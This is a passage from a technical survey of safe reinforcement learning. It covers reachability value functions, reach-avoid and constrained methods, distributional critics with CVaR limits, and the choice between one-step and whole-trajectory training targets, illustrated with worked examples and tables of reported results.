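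El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the rejected idea, because it has one great advantage. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. In its simplest one-step form, their recursion is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }

They prove that the recursion is a contraction and that its solution is negative exactly when the true value is. The value function comes from earlier work by Choi and colleagues, but the recursion for learning it is new. In the crash example, the value is −γⁿ, which is negative at every distance from the crash.

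| Steps to the crash | True value | Fisac, γ = 0.9 | Fisac, γ = 0.99 | El-Hajj, γ = 0.9 | El-Hajj, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 7 | −1 | +0.04 | −0.86 | −0.48 | −0.93 |
| 69 | −1 | +1.00 | +0.0003 | −0.0007 | −0.50 |
| 300 | −1 | +1.00 | +0.90 | about −10⁻¹⁴ | −0.05 |
| No crash | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a drawback. With an infinite horizon, every state from which the agent can stay safe forever gets a value of exactly 0, however large its margin. The critic has to separate 0 from −0.0007, and a network whose typical error is 0.01 can't do that. A learned critic may therefore still score a distant crash as safe, now because of approximation error rather than the equation. It also can't rank two safe actions, since both score 0, so a positive threshold can't serve as a buffer. With a finite horizon, safe states keep positive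 values, but these are also small when the horizon is long.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on two small systems with known equations of motion. In the first, a point mass had to reach a target, which it can do from every state, so there was no boundary to learn. In the second, more informative test, a car with constant speed and a limited turning rate had to avoid a disc. They trained a small network, and its zero line closely matched that of a grid solution of the undiscounted problem. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that a doomed car hits the disc within about a second, during which the discount shrinks values to no less than a third of their original size. The test therefore gives little evidence about crashes that lie far ahead. Their convergence proof also covers only the exact recursion and its discretised version, and they leave open whether training with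 a network converges.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the minimum with a cost that accumulates over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and defines the cost so that the total is negative exactly on the backward reachable tube.

### Reaching a goal without failing

A robot can usually stay safe by never moving, so in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) ask whether an agent can reach a target without entering the failure set first. Separate critics for reaching and avoiding can't answer this. There may be states from which the agent can reach the target or stay safe but not both, and others from which it can't stay safe forever but can reach the target before it fails.

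Let m(s) be a second margin that is positive inside the target and negative outside. The value is then positive only if the agent reaches the target with an unbroken record of positive safety margins:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ m(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

Hsu and colleagues discount this value in the same way as Fisac and colleagues, with min{ ℓ(s), m(s) } as the outcome when the episode ends at once. This time the error is on the cautious side, because an episode that ends before the agent arrives counts as a failure, so the discounted value is never above the true one. If the target is n steps away, m is −1 until arrival and 1 afterwards, and the safety margin is 1 throughout, the value is 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.9, the critic wrongly scores a target 7 steps away as out of reach, but an exact solution never scores success as possible when it isn't.

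Neural networks broke this guarantee in practice. Hsu and colleagues ran the learned policies from many states and compared the outcomes with the critic's predictions:

| System | State dimensions | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker against defender, two cars | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

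A false success is a state from which the critic predicted that the policy would reach the target safely, but the policy did not. These rates are high for systems this small, and in all four cases false successes were more common than false failures, the opposite of what the theory implies. For the two single cars, Hsu and colleagues replaced the critic's prediction with a simulation of the learned policy. This removed the false successes by construction, but it requires an accurate simulator.

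The margin-based objective still had a clear advantage over ordinary rewards and penalties. In a two-dimensional task, a particle had to drift upwards into a box without touching three obstacles. Training with a penalty for collisions worked only if the penalty was large enough, and even then the paths often passed close to the obstacles. When the three obstacles were replaced with two thin ones, the penalty-trained policies failed to steer around them when they started directly underneath, while the reach-avoid policies got nearly every starting point right.

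### Safety alongside a task

The safest action is often bad for the task, and an agent deep inside the safe region doesn't need to take it. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) therefore train a critic of the current policy rather than the safest one, and use it as a constraint. The policy must maximise reward subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0 at every starting state from which safety is possible.

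Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the average cost over all runs, with a single weight in the training objective to balance cost against reward. Yu and colleagues need a weight for each state, so they train another network to produce it. The weight rises wherever V^π(s) is negative. Inside the backward reachable tube, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the weight would grow without limit, and they cap it at a large number. In those states, the safety term far outweighs the reward, and the policy just tries to keep the violation small.

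The simplest test used a point mass with limited acceleration, whose position and speed had to stay within bounds. The critic's learned safe set closely matched the one computed numerically. In the next test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond the permitted altitudes. The trained policy never violated the limits and followed the circle closely where it lay within them, while a baseline built on a hand-designed safety function only flew back and forth horizontally. On three navigation tasks with 76 or 112 sensor readings, the method also had the best record of satisfying the constraint.

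These results describe the policies at the end of training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe region. Their critic also uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, so it too underestimates the danger of distant crashes.

In October 2026, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combined task and safety in a single value function. Without the disturbances that they also include, it is

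Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, ℓ(s) } + γ min{ r + E( max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ), Q_safe(s, a) }

Q_safe is a discounted reachability critic of the current policy, and it acts as a ceiling on the task value, Q. The agent maximises reward where the ceiling is high, but looks for safer actions where it is low, because more reward can't raise the value there. The two functions depend on each other, because Q determines the policy that Q_safe evaluates, so Rao and colleagues update the safety critic faster.

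The ceiling can also get in the way inside the safe region, where it would penalise a good policy for collecting too much reward. To prevent this, the designer multiplies the margin by a large factor K. The proof of optimal performance requires

K ≥ (2 − γ) r_max / ( (1 − γ) δ )

where δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, of the safe policies in question. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.1, K has to be at least 1,010. Rao and colleagues warn that such factors can make training unstable, and in practice they tune K by hand.

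The method was tested on 11 simulated locomotion and balancing tasks in which an opponent pushed the agent towards failure. Each figure comes from 300 runs of each of five trained policies. The method's average safety cost per run was highest on a hopping robot, at 0.03. A conventional safety filter, which lets a task policy act until it comes close to danger, was nearly as safe on most tasks but earned less reward on 10 of the 11. On the hopping robot, the method earned a reward of 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170. Some constrained methods earned more reward than this method on individual tasks, but usually with more violations.

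The theoretical guarantee is limited because it assumes that the safety critic gives a clearly negative score to every action that could let an opponent push the agent out of the safe region. This assumption can fail. In the crash example with γ = 0.99, an action that makes a crash certain 100 steps later gets a positive score. The experiments probably avoided the problem because a robot that has lost its balance or exceeded its speed limit fails quickly.

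### When outcomes depend on chance

So far, the present state and the action have determined the next state. If chance also plays a part, a critic trained on the margin learns some kind of average, which can hide a real risk, as it did for the car on a possibly wet road. Such a critic can also rank an option above one that is less likely to fail. Suppose the worst margin on one road is +10 metres nine times out of ten and −1 metre otherwise, while on another road it is always +1 metre. A critic of the expected worst margin ranks the first road higher, because its average is 8.9 metres and the second road's is 1 metre. But the first road has a 10% chance of failure and the second has none, so a critic of failure probability ranks the second higher.

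Even the kind of average differs between methods. Yu and colleagues take the minimum first and then average over next states, though their theory assumes there is only one. Rao and colleagues average first and then take the minimum. Suppose the present margin is 2 metres, and the value at the next state is +10 or −4 metres with equal probability. Ignoring the discount, the two results are

- minimum first: ½ · 2 + ½ · (−4) = −1
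- average first: min{ 2, ½ · 10 + ½ · (−4) } = 2

One critic scores the state as unsafe and the other scores it as safe, but neither score shows that the chance of failure is 50%. Averaging first never gives the lower result, so it is the more optimistic choice. RESPO, one of the methods that Jang and colleagues compared with EigenSafe, handles random environments by also estimating the chance of a violation.

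The traditional answer in control engineering is to leave probability out. An imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance d, such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch, from a fixed set, and the agent prepares for the worst choice:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of ( min over d of V(s′) ) }

A positive value now guarantees safety against every disturbance in the set. In the wet-road example, the value is −10 metres whether the chance of a wet road is one in ten or one in a million. Ganai and colleagues note that this can make the agent too conservative. Instead of assigning probabilities, the designer chooses which disturbances to include in the set. If the set is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover some disturbances that occur, and if it is too large, hardly any state counts as safe.

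The order in which the agent and its opponent move also matters. In the formulations of Akametalu and colleagues and of Rao and colleagues, the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing the disturbance. Jiang and colleagues instead put a state in the backward reachable tube if a single disturbance, fixed in advance, defeats every control, and in the safe set if a single control withstands every disturbance. They call the safe set the complement of the tube, but a car that has to steer into a gust without knowing which side it will come from may belong to neither. Some steering plan works against each gust, but no single plan works against all of them.

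When a network also plays the opponent, the guarantee depends on how well the opponent has learned. Hsu and colleagues tested this in their game between two cars. They took 500 starting positions from which the attacker reached the target against the learned defender, and replaced the defender's moves with an exhaustive search over about 59,000 sequences of turns. The search found a way to stop the attacker in 33% of these positions, so the learned defender was too weak and made the attacker's chances look better than they were. For positions where the attacker had lost to the learned defender, the error rate was only 1.2%.

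## Learning the whole distribution of future cost

Training against an imaginary opponent prepares the agent for every disturbance in a set, however unlikely. A distributional critic learns how likely each future cost is, so the designer can limit the CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible cost.

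### When the distribution adds information

For a single yes-or-no failure without discounting, the distribution adds nothing. The cost is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, so the failure probability p determines the whole distribution. The worst fraction α of runs contains the failures first, and safe runs only if there are too few failures to fill it:

CVaR_α = min(1, p/α)

A limit of 0.5 on the CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore the same as a limit of 0.05 on p. An ordinary critic of failure probability can enforce the limit on p with a stricter threshold.

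When costs accumulate or vary in size, policies with the same mean cost can have different CVaRs. Suppose one policy always costs 1, while another costs 50 with probability 2% and nothing otherwise. Both have a mean cost of 1. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the first policy is 1. For the second, the worst tenth of runs consists of the 2% that cost 50 and another 8% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 0.02 · 50 / 0.1 = 10.

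Discounting also gives a yes-or-no failure a distribution worth learning, though its CVaR can mislead. Three situations described earlier all had a discounted failure score of 0.09 with γ = 0.99. Their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are very different:

- certain failure after 240 steps: 0.09
- a 0.1% risk at every step: 0.62
- a 9.1% risk at the next step and none afterwards: 0.90

The tail average makes the certain failure look safer because that failure always comes late. In principle, the share of outcomes above 0 still gives the probability of ever failing. But a failure 1,000 steps away contributes only 0.00004, which a network can't distinguish from 0.

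### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made the distribution of returns a central object of reinforcement learning. They trace the idea to work from the 1970s and 1980s, but later researchers had mostly used it for special purposes. Written for costs, with Z(s, a) as the random total of future cost, their equation is

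Z(s, a) =ᴰ c + γZ(s′, a′)

The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. The right side is a mixture of the distributions at each possible next state and action, weighted by their probabilities, with every value multiplied by γ and added to the present cost c. For example, if there is no discounting and a step has cost 1, the agent might reach a state with no further cost with probability 0.9, and otherwise reach one where the remaining cost is 10 or 20 with equal chance. The total is then 1 with probability 0.9, 11 with probability 0.05 and 21 with probability 0.05. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

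Bellemare and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy, this recursion is a contraction in the Wasserstein distance, so it has only one solution, as the recursion for the discounted failure probability does. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average gap between their matching quantiles, where the quantile at level τ is the value that the cost stays at or below with probability τ.

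This guarantee does not extend to a critic whose update always uses the best next action. The mean still converges, but the update is not a contraction in any metric over distributions, because a tiny change in the means can switch the preferred action and so change the entire distribution. Most distributional safety critics avoid this problem by evaluating the current policy, although that policy keeps changing during training.

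### Learning quantiles

A network can output only finitely many numbers, so it has to approximate the distribution. C51, the first algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, assigns a probability to each of 51 fixed values. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, point out that C51 doesn't necessarily minimise the Wasserstein distance the theory relies on. They instead fix the probabilities and let the network learn the values. For each state and action, the network outputs N numbers θ₁, …, θ_N, each with probability 1/N. Each θᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), so with N = 10 the levels run from 5% to 95%.

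The learner can estimate a quantile, which it can't observe directly, by penalising errors unequally. Let δ be a sampled cost minus the current estimate. The quantile loss is τδ when the estimate is too low and (1 − τ)|δ| when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, a sample above the estimate raises it nine times as much as a sample below lowers it. These updates balance when nine samples fall below the estimate for every one above it, which makes the estimate the 90% quantile.

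Each training update has three steps:

1. Draw a transition from the replay buffer, and let the current policy choose the next action a′.
2. Take the quantiles θ′ⱼ that the target network predicts for s′ and a′, and turn each into a target c + γθ′ⱼ.
3. Compare every target with every estimate, δᵢⱼ = c + γθ′ⱼ − θᵢ, and adjust the network to reduce the average loss.

The quantile loss has a sharp corner at δ = 0, so most implementations replace it with the quantile Huber loss:

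ρ(δ) = |τ − 1(δ < 0)| · L(δ)/κ

Here 1(δ < 0) equals 1 for a negative error and 0 otherwise. L(δ) is δ²/2 when |δ| is at most κ, and κ(|δ| − κ/2) beyond that. The quadratic part makes training smoother, but the result is no longer an exact quantile. The bias depends on the scale of the costs. If the designer divides all costs by 50, so that the rare cost of 50 becomes 1, and sets κ = 1, every error falls in the quadratic part. The estimate of the 99% quantile then settles at 0.67 instead of 1, and the estimate of the 90% quantile settles at 0.16 instead of 0.

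The CVaR is the average of the quantiles above level 1 − α. For the policy with the rare cost of 50, an exact critic with 50 quantiles has 49 zeros and one 50, so the top five average 10, which is the correct CVaR at α = 0.1. With 20 quantiles, the highest level is 97.5%, so all 20 are zero. The critic misses the cost of 50 and estimates the mean as 0 instead of 1.

An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level τ as an extra input, so it doesn't need fixed levels. To estimate the CVaR, the learner averages the network's outputs at K random levels between 1 − α and 1, which adds sampling noise. In the same example, each random level has a one-in-five chance of landing on the high-cost outcome, so with K = 16 the estimate of 10 has a standard error of 5.

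### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses a distributional critic to limit the tail of the cost distribution. It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The motivating example is an agent that can move twice, earning a reward of 1 and incurring a cost of 1 each time. The expected cost is limited to 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step stays within this limit on average, but 81% of its runs exceed it, with a cost of 2.

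Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, trains the policy to maximise

Q_reward(s, a) − ω · CVaR_α(s, a)

The safety weight ω rises while the critic's CVaR is above the limit and falls while it is below. The first version of the critic has two networks, one for the mean Q of the future cost and one for its variance V. Their variance equation simplifies to

V(s, a) = γ²( average of V(s′, a′) + variance of Q(s′, a′) )

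The uncertainty about the future cost therefore comes partly from uncertainty that remains at the next step and partly from not knowing which next step will occur. If the total cost has a Gaussian distribution, the CVaR follows directly:

CVaR_α = Q + ( φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α ) · √V

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its quantile function. The policy that costs 50 in 2% of runs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7, for which the formula gives the following results:

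| α | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 19.7 |

The formula is too cautious at α = 0.1 and far too optimistic at α = 0.01, where accuracy matters most for rare disasters. Better training can't fix this, because the mean and variance are already exact.

Yang and colleagues tested the Gaussian version in a simulated navigation task with one hazardous area. Each step inside the area cost 1, and the limit was 15 per run. The results below come from 300 test runs per method, spread over three training seeds:

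| What the method limited | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR at α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The policy in the first row kept its average cost within the limit, but nearly all of that cost came from the worst tenth of the runs. The policy in the last row met the limit even in the tail, but had a lower return.

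It's less clear that the distribution was responsible. When fewer than one run in ten has any cost, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is ten times the mean, and the last two rows fit this pattern. For such policies, limiting the CVaR to 15 is the same as limiting the mean to 1.5. The experiment had no baseline with a stricter limit on the mean, and such a baseline might have done just as well.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network. To compare the two, they designed a game in which spies go on missions and leave traces, which count as cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is nearly Gaussian. In the other, unproductive spies retire after five missions, so the cost distribution has two peaks. In the first version, both critics kept the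 CVaR at α = 0.1 within the limit. In the second, the Gaussian critic met its limit only for α between 0.7 and 1, while the quantile critic met it at every level tested.

Yang and colleagues then used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 and 1,000 test runs per method across ten seeds:

| Critic and α | Point robot: mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Return | Car robot: mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Return |
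|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 23.1 | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

Only the quantile versions met their limits on both tasks. But the gap is just as striking at α = 1, where the method limits only the mean and the shape of the tail doesn't matter. The quantile critic's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come mainly from better training, not from a better description of the tail. The Gaussian version's safety weight quickly became small, which suggests that its critic underestimated the cost and scored an unsafe policy as safe. Yang and colleagues suspect that quantile regression helps exploration and prevents overfitting. They acknowledge that the Huber loss can bias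 the quantiles, but leave the size of this bias to future work.

The safer policies had lower returns. With the quantile critic, the car robot's return was close to zero, so it rarely completed its task of pressing the right button.

### Several limits at once, and thinner tails

A walking robot has to satisfy several constraints together. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, trained simulated two- and four-legged robots to follow speed commands while limiting body tilt, keeping the body high enough and matching a schedule of foot contacts. A simple method repairs one violated constraint at a time, which can make another worse. Kim and colleagues instead look for the smallest policy change g that reduces the violated constraints and preserves the others:

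minimise ½ gᵀHg subject to gₖᵀg + cₖ ≤ 0 for every constraint k

H measures how strongly a parameter change alters the policy, gₖ is the gradient of constraint k, and cₖ is the required improvement in that constraint, capped at what a small policy change can achieve. The next best method took 1.93 times as many training steps as this one to satisfy all three constraints.

These experiments used α = 1, so that figure is not evidence about tail risk. In separate Safety Gym tests with α = 0.25, the method had 1.78 times fewer constraint violations than the next best. But in those tests too, Kim and colleagues used the learned quantiles only to compute a mean and a standard deviation, which they put into the same formula as the Gaussian critic. Their method therefore shares the Gaussian critic's errors on rare, large costs.

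Kim and colleagues also found that the costs of Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic hardly changed with α in their tests. They attribute this to the way it averages the CVaR over states. Suppose one run in ten starts in a state that always leads to a cost of 10, and the others start in states that always lead to no cost. Because each state's cost is fixed, its CVaR equals its mean, and the average over states is 1. The CVaR over all runs at α = 0.1 is 10. The average over states is never higher than the CVaR over all runs, so limiting the average can miss part of the risk.

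Small values of α also make estimation harder. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the error in the CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α. This bound is about three times the quantile error at α = 0.1 and ten times at α = 0.01. They still train the policy on the critic's CVaR, but they adjust the safety weight using the costs of recent runs. This prevents an optimistic critic from lowering the weight by mistake, which seems to have happened with the Gaussian version. On a simulated four-legged runner with a cost limit of 25, their method had an average cost of 3.6, compared with 10.6 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, and a return of 3,104, compared with 2,846. It had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 tasks.

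### Quantiles of the worst margin

The same technique can help a reachability critic account for chance. On the possibly wet road, the average worst margin was +8 metres even though a crash was possible. A critic that learns the distribution of the worst margin can instead average over the worst tenth of outcomes. That average is −10 metres, which shows the risk of a crash.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train such a critic by applying quantile regression to the discounted reachability equation. With R(s, a) as the random worst margin, their targets follow

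R(s, a) =ᴰ (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), R(s′, a′) }

The quantiles show how much the outcome varies, but the discount still makes distant failures look too safe.

Their aim was to let an agent learn to reach new goals without failing on the way. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, together with the margin critics and a second set of quantile critics for the time the safety policy needs to reach a calm set of states, such as those with the pole nearly upright and still. The safety policy earns 1 for every step in the calm set. If it arrives after T steps and stays, its discounted total is x = γ^T/(1 − γ), so the learner can recover the time from the total:

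T = log((1 − γ)x) / log γ

A second policy then learns to reach goals, and the critics' predictions determine when the safety policy overrides it. In the cart-pole version, the safety policy takes over when the worst tenth of its predicted return times average more than 70 steps. It hands back control when the goal policy's proposed action brings this average below 30. Margins are scaled from 0 at the permitted limits to 1 midway between them, and if the worst tenth average less than 0.1, the rule sets the return time to its maximum.

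Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole and on a simulated drone, both of which fail if the agent does nothing. None of the 12 cart-pole runs of 500,000 steps had more than 27 failures, and none of the nine drone runs of a million steps had more than 7. Some runs had no failures. An ordinary goal-reaching learner failed far more often, but it reached about 98% of the cart-pole goals, compared with 70% for the safer method. Some of the missed goals were close to the permitted limits.

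A version that judged risk only by the margin gave catastrophic results in early tests, so the return time was essential. On cart-pole, using the margin critics both to train the safety policy and to decide when to switch worked best. On the drone, using them only to decide when to switch led to the fewest failures.

### Randomness and ignorance

A distributional critic describes the randomness that remains when the agent knows its state and action, such as whether a road is wet. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. More data does not reduce it, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data.

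The width of the predicted distribution is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the prediction. Suppose a critic learns from 100 runs of the policy whose cost is 50 in 2% of runs and 0 in the rest. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 runs has a cost of 50, in which case the critic would predict a cost of 0 at every quantile and a CVaR of 0 at every α. The predicted distribution would have no spread, even though it is badly wrong. In a state unlike any in the data, the predicted quantiles are extrapolations, and their spread can be narrow or wide regardless of the true spread of costs.

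One way to estimate ignorance is to train several critics from different random starting points and measure how much their estimates differ. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that their critics' estimates differed hugely before a typical cart-pole failure. All the cart-pole failures they analysed happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. They conclude that the safety policy had too little training in those situations, and they suggest including the difference between estimates in the switching rule. The number of failures depended heavily on the starting safety policy. With the best of four, three training runs had no failures, while the worst led to more than 25.

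McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement for the opposite purpose, to make an agent try unfamiliar actions. Their agent explores with a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost. For each quantile k, the low estimate is

q_low,k = (mean of quantile k across critics) − β · (standard deviation across critics)

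They compute the CVaR from these lowered quantiles, so the agent still considers the high-cost tail but assumes that, where it is uncertain, the true cost is lower than estimated. Methods that deliberately overestimate cost make the opposite assumption.

A maze experiment shows why optimism can help. A short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, a long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's mean cost is 4.7, within the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. Only the long route is therefore acceptable, but a risk-averse agent may never explore it enough to learn this. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic learned the long route in 6 of 10 training runs, and the optimistic version learned it in all 10. With a 10% chance of a guard, they learned it in 3 and 8 of 10 runs, respectively.

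The benefits were smaller elsewhere. On two robot navigation tasks, most differences in reward and cost were within the variation between seeds. In a simulation of heating and cooling a building during power cuts, the optimistic agent improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299, with almost the same CVaR. McCarthy and colleagues' method does not guarantee safety during training, and optimism about cost can lead the agent into real danger.

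Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to limit this danger with a method called COX-Q. When an exploratory step would push the expected cost above the limit, COX-Q shortens it. When the agent is already over the limit, it changes the direction of exploration so that neither the estimated reward nor the estimated cost gets worse.

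COX-Q also corrects a bias in the cost critic. A policy that searches for low-cost actions tends to find those whose cost the critic has underestimated. COX-Q therefore pools the quantiles of all its cost critics, sorts them and drops the lowest before computing the training targets. This raises the estimates but distorts the distribution. In navigation tasks, where costs were rare, dropping too many quantiles could hinder learning, so Li and colleagues dropped none. The critics then underestimated costs early in training, which Li and colleagues consider a bigger obstacle in such tasks than the method of exploration.

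They also trained each method once on three simulated driving scenarios and tested it in 2,000 runs per scenario:

| Scenario | Outcome | CAL | Optimistic method of McCarthy and colleagues | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
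| | Timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |

CAL uses a cautious estimate of the mean cost. In this test, the optimistic method used the same type of critic as COX-Q, so the difference between the last two columns reflects exploration. During training, COX-Q had at most about half as many collisions and off-road events as the optimistic method. However, it collided in 5% of the overtaking tests. Each method had only one training run, which is weak evidence for small differences.

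Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is how reliably it estimates its own ignorance. All the critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, which pushes them towards the same predictions. Their predictions may therefore agree even in unfamiliar states, where disagreement should serve as a warning.

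## Training targets: one step ahead or whole trajectories

Most of the critics described so far train towards their own estimate one step ahead. The designer could instead wait until a run ends and train every state in it towards what actually happened. All safety critics face this choice, including those for language models. For a critic of failure probability, the recorded outcome is 1 if the run later entered the failure set and 0 if it didn't. For a reachability critic, it is the lowest margin in the rest of the recording:

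y = min{ ℓ(s_t), ℓ(s_{t+1}), …, ℓ(s_T) }

Here T is the last recorded step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Monte Carlo target. An n-step target lies between the two, because it combines n recorded margins with the critic's estimate at the state that follows them:

y = min{ ℓ(s_t), …, ℓ(s_{t+n−1}), V(s_{t+n}) }

In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, for example, So, Serlin and colleagues (2023) trained a critic on recorded segments, storing the first state, the lowest margin and the last state of each. The method worked on systems as large as a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state dimensions.

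### A failure at the end of a ten-state chain

Suppose an agent passes through ten states in order, and the tenth is a failure. The margin is 1 in the first nine states and −1 in the tenth. The critic has the correct value for the tenth state but starts with an estimate of 1 for all the others. In one sweep, the learner updates each state's estimate once, using the estimates from before the sweep.

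With one-step targets, the first sweep corrects the ninth state, the second corrects the eighth, and the first state isn't corrected until the ninth sweep. Three-step targets correct three states per sweep, so they need three sweeps, and full-trajectory targets need only one.

These counts assume that each update replaces the old estimate completely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap in sweeps is much larger:

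| Target | Sweeps until the first state scores as unsafe, η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 9 | 87 |
| Three steps | 3 | 27 |
| Full trajectory | 1 | 7 |

Even with one-step targets, a learner with η = 1 could finish in one sweep if it started at the failure and worked backwards. Random batches from a replay buffer don't follow that order, and a lagging target network further delays the spread of information about the failure.

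*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) points out that an n-step target reduces the number of updates needed to carry information back from a distant outcome only by a constant factor. Its method instead joins two estimates, one from a state to a midpoint and one from the midpoint to a goal. The distance covered can double with each sweep, so nine steps take four sweeps and 1,000 steps take ten. The method is for reaching goals in environments without randomness. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes depend on chance, the method converges to the value of the luckiest route to the goal. If the goal were a failure, a state with a 50% chance of failing two steps later would therefore get the same score as a state that was certain to fail.

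### What one-step targets gain from shared states

One-step learning has a statistical advantage that the chain example doesn't show, because the chain has only one path. Suppose engineers shove a robot in 100 different ways, 100 times each. Each kind of shove makes the robot stumble 10% of the time, and 10% of stumbles end in a fall, so the true failure probability is 1%. An estimate from the falls recorded for one kind of shove has a standard error of 1 percentage point, as large as the probability itself, and there is a 37% chance that those 100 runs include no falls.

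A one-step critic estimates the probability of failure after a stumble from all 1,000 or so stumbles, whichever shove caused them. For each shove, it then only has to estimate the stumble rate, and the standard error drops to about 0.3 percentage points.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023) analyze this pooling theoretically in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. The gain depends on how often trajectories with different starts pass through the same later states, and it vanishes if they never do. In a randomly generated chain of 120 steps with five possible states at each step, one-step learning cut the mean squared error to about a fifth of that from whole-trajectory learning. For the difference in value between two starting states, which a filter uses to compare actions, the error was up to 100 times smaller.

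Pooling assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future. If one kind of shove also damages a knee joint and the sensors don't show it, a stumble after that shove is more dangerous than a stumble that looks the same after another shove, but the one-step critic gives both the same average risk. A critic trained on recorded outcomes can still learn that this shove is worse.

Recorded outcomes also depend on the policy that produced them, so a full trajectory from an old policy shows only whether that policy failed. A one-step critic can reuse the old transitions to evaluate a new policy by computing each target with the next action the new policy would choose.

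The usual compromise between one-step targets and full outcomes is TD(λ), Sutton's version of temporal-difference learning with an adjustable parameter. Sutton proposed temporal-difference learning in 1988, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD(λ) as using one-step targets at λ = 0, full outcomes at λ = 1, and a blend of the two in between.

### λ-Reachability

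Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to the worst safety margin in *λ-Reachability*. They draw a new horizon at random for every update:

1. Pick a recorded state s_t and draw a number of steps n, with probability (1 − λ)λ^(n−1).
2. Find the lowest recorded margin among s_t, …, s_{t+n−1}.
3. With probability δ^n, include the critic's own estimate V(s_{t+n}) in the minimum. Otherwise, leave it out.
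4. Move V(s_t) towards the result.

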